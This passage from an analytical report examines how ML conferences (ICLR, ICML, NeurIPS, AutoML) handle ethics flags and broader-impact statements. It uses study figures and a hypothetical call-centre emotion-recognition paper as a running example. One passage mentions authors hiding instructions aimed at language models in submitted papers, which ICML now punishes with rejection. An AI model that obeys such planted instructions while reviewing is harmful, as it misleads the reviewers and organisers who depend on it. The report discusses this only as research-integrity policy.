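Procedures include consent, oversight and access to data, while methods include the data, models and experiments themselves. If the call-centre team added a paragraph warning that managers might misuse the scores, that would count as a change of wording. Obtaining the workers' consent would be a change of procedure, and testing the model on different accents would be a change of method. Only 76 papers, or 17%, had changes to procedures, methods or both. Their authors removed identifying details, added safety evaluations or sought approval from a review board, for instance.

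To learn why, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers. While reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often replied at length to an ethical criticism and conceded part of it, but the next version of the paper left out some of these concessions. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern.

They invited 25 authors to interviews, and three accepted. One thought peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another accepted several concerns as fair, and the team cut the criticised material and recruited 5,000 participants for a further round of annotation. This author still described review as "an editorial process". The third had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. These accounts fit the pattern in the papers, but three volunteers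 cannot show how common such attitudes are.

### How far the figures support the conclusion

Nishi and colleagues conclude that authors often reframe their papers in response to ethics flags but seldom redirect their research. Their counts describe the traced papers well but are weaker evidence of what flags cause.

The 446 resubmissions are only 24% of the flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn. Some of the missing teams may have abandoned their projects because of the flag, which would be its strongest possible effect, but Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe this. They also left out the other 641 flagged papers, most of which ICLR presumably accepted. The organisers had the most influence over accepted papers, because they could make acceptance conditional on changes. If later chairs kept a threshold close to the 4.5 used in 2023, many of the papers in the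 study were flagged but never received an ethics review. The results therefore reflect the effect of a single reviewer's objection more than that of review by an ethics committee.

The lack of a comparison group of similar, unflagged papers could bias the result in the other direction. Authors revise most papers before resubmitting them, and some would have added a safety test or a consent procedure anyway, so it is unclear how many of the 76 changes were due to the flag.

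Some flags were probably also mistaken, since the 2021 NeurIPS experiment showed that reviewers often disagree about which papers to flag. Nishi and colleagues did not judge whether each concern was justified, and it is reasonable to leave research unchanged when a concern is unfounded. Of the 25 cases they read closely, six involved practices that the authors already followed.

How to judge the result also depends on what a flag is supposed to achieve. If the aim is openness about harm, as in the FCA proposal, some of the 153 papers with new wording may be successes, and authors made some relevant change in just over half of the 446. The low 17% figure matters more to those who expect ethics review to change the research itself.

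### Making flags follow a paper

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper should confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag, including the type of concern and whether they changed the research or disputed the criticism. The new conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to look at the issue. The ordinary reviewers and area chairs would not see the earlier review, its scores or the name of the venue, so an unfair flag should not prejudice them.

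This would help most with papers that scored too low for an ethics review the first time. It would depend on authors' honesty, although organisers could check ICLR's public reviews. They could not check most papers rejected by NeurIPS or ICML, which release reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree. Mistaken flags would also create work at every later venue, even if the independent reviewer dismissed them quickly.

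Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to match reviewers to papers more closely and to require a preliminary ethics submission early in a project. Early submissions would create a lot of work for a conference with almost 20,000 papers to review. But the call-centre team could then get ethics feedback before the employer handed over the recordings, when there was still time to ask the workers for permission.

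## The required impact statement at ICML

Among the conferences covered so far, only ICML now requires an impact statement in every ordinary research paper. It introduced the rule in 2024, three years after NeurIPS dropped its own. But ICML provides two ready-made sentences that name no consequences, and authors can use them as the whole statement.

### How ICML took over the NeurIPS rules

Hullman heard in 2020 that ICML would adopt the NeurIPS requirement the next year, but ICML's 2021 call for papers does not mention research ethics. In the 2022 call, ICML banned plagiarism and the misuse of confidential submissions but did not ask authors about the effects of their work on society.

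The organisers dealt with those effects on a separate page, ICML's *Publication Ethics*. The 2022 edition required authors to follow the NeurIPS Ethics Guidelines, which meant making a reasonable effort to identify the risks of their methods, data and applications, then explaining their decisions and possible ways to reduce the risks.

In 2023 ICML added paper guidelines, a list of questions adapted from the 2022 NeurIPS checklist. One question was whether authors had discussed negative impacts on society, such as disinformation or loss of privacy. Authors checked their own papers against the list, and the organisers told reviewers to take it into account. ICML kept the same questions for 2024, and its 2024 call was the first to require an impact statement.

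The 2024 program chairs announced the change in a post reproduced by the IEEE Information Theory Society. Kolter, Heller and colleagues (2023) wrote in *ICML 2024* that a new ethics review committee would bring the conference closer to the practice at ICLR and NeurIPS. The committee did, but the compulsory statement set ICML apart from both conferences. The chairs gave no separate reason for the statement in the announcement.

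The main sentence of ICML's rule is identical to the one in the NeurIPS 2020 call. It requires authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering its ethical aspects and future consequences for society. ICML probably took the sentence from NeurIPS, since a whole sentence is unlikely to match by chance or through a common source, and ICML already credits NeurIPS for its ethics guidelines and checklist.

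ICML left out the next sentence, in which NeurIPS told authors to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. It also left out the stated aim of giving "a balanced perspective". Those omissions matter for the link to the FCA proposal, which mainly sought to stop authors writing only about benefits. An ICML impact statement that covered only benefits would comply with the wording of the call, although the 2024 paper guidelines would still prompt authors to consider harms.

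On 8 May 2025, ICML added a link to "this post written for NeurIPS 2020" for tips on writing the statement. The submission deadline had passed in January, so that year the link could help only authors who were preparing final versions. ICML does not name the post's author, and the description fits two texts: suggestions for NeurIPS authors by Hecht, the lead author of the FCA proposal, and a guide by Ashurst and colleagues. The 2023 paper guidelines had recommended some "unofficial guidance", which is how Ashurst and colleagues describe their guide, but this is only weak evidence that ICML meant the guide again in 2025. In either case, the organisers added the link more than a year after they introduced the requirement, so it cannot show where they got the idea.

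### The ready-made sentences

ICML provides text that authors may copy word for word if the consequences of their work are those "well established when advancing the field of Machine Learning". Authors who use it state that their goal is to advance machine learning and that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Kolter and colleagues described the text as a template for authors who see no ethical implications beyond those of machine learning in general.

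There is a reasonable case for allowing the standard text. A mathematician who proves a slightly better bound on an algorithm's running time may have nothing useful to say about its effects on society, and a page of invented consequences would waste readers' time. If such authors use the standard text, the longer statements may also be easier to notice.

The exemption is vaguer, however, than the "not applicable" option at NeurIPS. It applies when the consequences are already well established, and some authors could claim it for familiar harms such as biased predictions. Hecht and colleagues had proposed nearly the opposite as a first test, under which wide media coverage of a relevant harm was a reason to discuss it.

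Their argument that boilerplate is better than silence doesn't fit the ICML text well either. A stock paragraph shared by face recognition researchers might at least mention surveillance. The ICML sentences acknowledge that consequences exist but don't name any, so readers can't tell whether the authors thought about the question at all.

The organisers give authors one reason to be careful, warning that the statement "will be apparent if the paper is later flagged for ethics review". Authors who used the standard text for a risky application would then look careless. But the warning only works if reviewers notice the risk themselves, and the inconsistent flags in the NeurIPS experiment suggest that they often won't.

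### What authors wrote at NeurIPS in 2020

The NeurIPS statements give some idea of how many authors want to opt out of writing one. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. They treated anything longer than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They counted 185 papers, about 10%, as having opted out, although 45 of those were ambiguous.

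| Subject area | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

Even among theory papers, three-quarters had some kind of statement. The rate at ICML could be quite different, because ICML exempts more kinds of paper and its authors can copy a stock statement instead of writing "not applicable".

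The average NeurIPS statement was 169 words long, and the median was 138. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. Excluding that paper, statements in natural language processing averaged 223 words, compared with 166 in computer vision, which includes face recognition. Authors most often discussed established topics such as privacy, fairness, robustness and safety.

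Ashurst and colleagues also counted positive and negative words. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". They interpret this as a tendency to discuss benefits more than harms. Word counts are a crude measure, since an author who writes that a method carries no risk has also used a negative word. The gap is also fairly small for authors who, in the view of Hecht and colleagues, had previously written almost entirely about benefits. Perhaps the explicit request to discuss both benefits and harms had some effect, but there are no statements from an earlier year to compare these with.

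The statements also came from a narrow group of researchers, who were mostly predicting effects on other people. About 67% of the papers had an author at a North American institution and 13% had one at Google, while only three papers had one at an African institution.

Ashurst and colleagues concluded that conferences need better incentives, clearer guidance and more openness about how they use the statements. They also thought that one year with little guidance and few examples was too short to judge what the requirement could achieve. ICML has now required impact statements for three years, and its guidance is still mainly the standard text and a link.

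### A proposal to cite the critics

In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), Jessica Hullman mocked the ICML text as what researchers would think without any requirement, namely that their work is tremendously important for society but there's no room to go into it. Hullman had worked on two studies that Priyanka Nanayakkara led on the NeurIPS statements, and found that many statements mentioned privacy or fairness without engaging with research on either.

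Hullman suggested moving the discussion into the related work section, where authors would have to cite existing criticism of similar technology. Machine learning researchers have little training in predicting social effects, but they know how to find and summarise papers. They also understand that reviewers may object to a missing citation, but often cannot tell how an impact statement affects the decision. Many teams write the related work section early, so some might find a problem while they could still change the project.

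Hecht and colleagues had also asked for references, which ICML does not require. If it did, the call-centre team would have to look for studies of how emotion recognition performs on different accents, or of how monitoring affects workers, rather than write a vague sentence about fairness.

Nanayakkara pointed out that conferences ask authors for these statements partly because authors know their own work best. Hullman partly agreed, but thought it contradictory to believe both that the consequences need careful thought and that people who have never considered them will describe them well. Citations of critical work are easier to check than predictions, but a commenter on the post objected that if every paper had to include them, authors would copy the same few references from one another, and researchers would rush to publish the standard critique of each popular method.

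The commenter also proposed that a conference exempt a random half of its papers from the requirement and compare the results a year later. This experiment could show whether the requirement changes anything, which the NeurIPS figures cannot. But it would be hard to measure papers' effects on society after a year, because most have had none by then.

### The 2026 rules and the call-centre paper

In the 2026 call, ICML places the impact statement at the end of the paper, before the references and outside the eight-page limit. Authors can still use the standard text, which now has the corrected wording "none of which". Reviewers and area chairs can flag a paper for the ethics committee, whose members comment on it but cannot reject it. In extreme cases the program chairs can reject it on ethical grounds, "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", another phrase from the NeurIPS 2020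 call.

ICML's 2026 *Research Ethics*, which the organisers adapted from the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, has six categories of flag. The call-centre paper could be flagged under five of them.

| Flag | What ICML expects of authors | Problem in the call-centre paper |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | Acknowledge the risk and ideally analyse it | Errors on some accents |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | Discuss applications directly connected to human rights | Monitoring and discipline of staff |
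| Responsible research practice | Show approval by a review board, or an exemption | No information on consent |
| Privacy and security | Make reasonable efforts to keep people unidentifiable | Recordings of workers' voices |
| Legal compliance | Show, where appropriate, that they followed local law | Possible breach of the EU AI Act |
| Research integrity | Avoid plagiarism, fraud and similar misconduct | None known |

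The program chairs, rather than the ethics committee, decide cases in the last category. It includes hidden instructions to language models, which the organisers discovered in a handful of accepted papers shortly before the 2025 conference. Because the authors had probably already made travel plans, the organisers did not reject those papers. In 2026 such an instruction leads to rejection without review.

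Legal compliance would be the most serious problem for the call-centre team. ICML reproduces a list of practices banned by the European Union's AI Act and makes authors responsible for complying where the Act applies. The list includes systems that infer emotions in workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The team could argue that its promised support for stressed staff falls under this exception, but shorter waits for customers do not. It could also argue that the Act does not apply because the employer is outside Europe or nobody has deployed the model. Either argument would need an explanation that the ready-made sentences do not provide.

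The organisers added this list in 2025, when they also relaxed their demands on less certain risks. The 2024 edition of ICML's *Publication Ethics* required authors to discuss possible mitigations whenever their work involved risks, and a paper on weapons had to include reasonable recommendations for reducing the risks. The 2025 edition limited the duty to risks "directly associated" with the work and only encouraged authors to propose mitigations. It also no longer required them to address speculative uses of general-purpose methods comprehensively. These changes remain in force for 2026.

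The narrower duty is sensible for a new training algorithm, which people could use for almost anything. It would not help the call-centre team as long as their introduction describes the workplace application. If they removed the call centre from the introduction and presented the model as a general method for recognising emotion in speech, they could describe its use by managers as speculative, although they would still have to explain where the recordings came from. The rule gives authors a reason to write less about applications, much as Hullman had feared that the NeurIPS rules would discourage candour.

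Under another 2026 rule, in place since 2024, authors whose dataset contains copyrighted material should acknowledge and address this in the impact statement. The ready-made text alone would not meet this expectation, even if the paper had no other ethical problem. Many language models are trained on text from the web, much of it under copyright, so authors who train one should usually write something of their own.

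Position papers, which argue for a view about the field, need no impact statement. ICML explains in its call for these papers that the paper itself should describe the impact. This is reasonable for a paper about regulation or privacy, though an author can argue for a policy without considering who might suffer from it.

ICML also decided to publish the original submission and reviews of every paper accepted in 2026, alongside the final version. This will let researchers see whether authors rewrote a standard impact statement after a reviewer objected. Nishi and colleagues did not study accepted papers at ICLR.

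### The AutoML Conference

The AutoML Conference, a smaller meeting on automating the design of machine learning systems, also adapted its ethics rules from NeurIPS but asks more of its authors. Its paper template has a section for a broader impact statement. Under guidelines written in September 2023 or later, authors should use this section to discuss possible harm to society and how they conducted the research. They should also explain how to reduce any risks they identify, without speculating excessively.

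The AutoML guidelines cite the FCA proposal by name, unlike ICML's calls and ethics pages. The organisers credit Hecht and colleagues with saying that researchers can no longer assume their work will benefit the world. They probably found the reference in the NeurIPS text they were adapting, since NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) quote almost the same words.

AutoML's organisers recognise that most papers present general methods and that harm usually becomes visible only in applications, but they still want authors to mention possible misuse. If a harmful application is not essential to the research, they suggest replacing it, for example by testing a classifier on birds instead of people's ethnicity. The call-centre team could test a general speech method on recordings by consenting actors, but it could not replace the workplace application if the purpose of the research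 was to monitor staff.

The AutoML list of possible harms includes increased surveillance of workers and damage to their autonomy, dignity or privacy. The team would have to address these harms directly and explain whether the workers had consented. The organisers do not expect ethics feedback to decide most cases, but they could reject the paper if the team had no adequate answer to a substantial concern.
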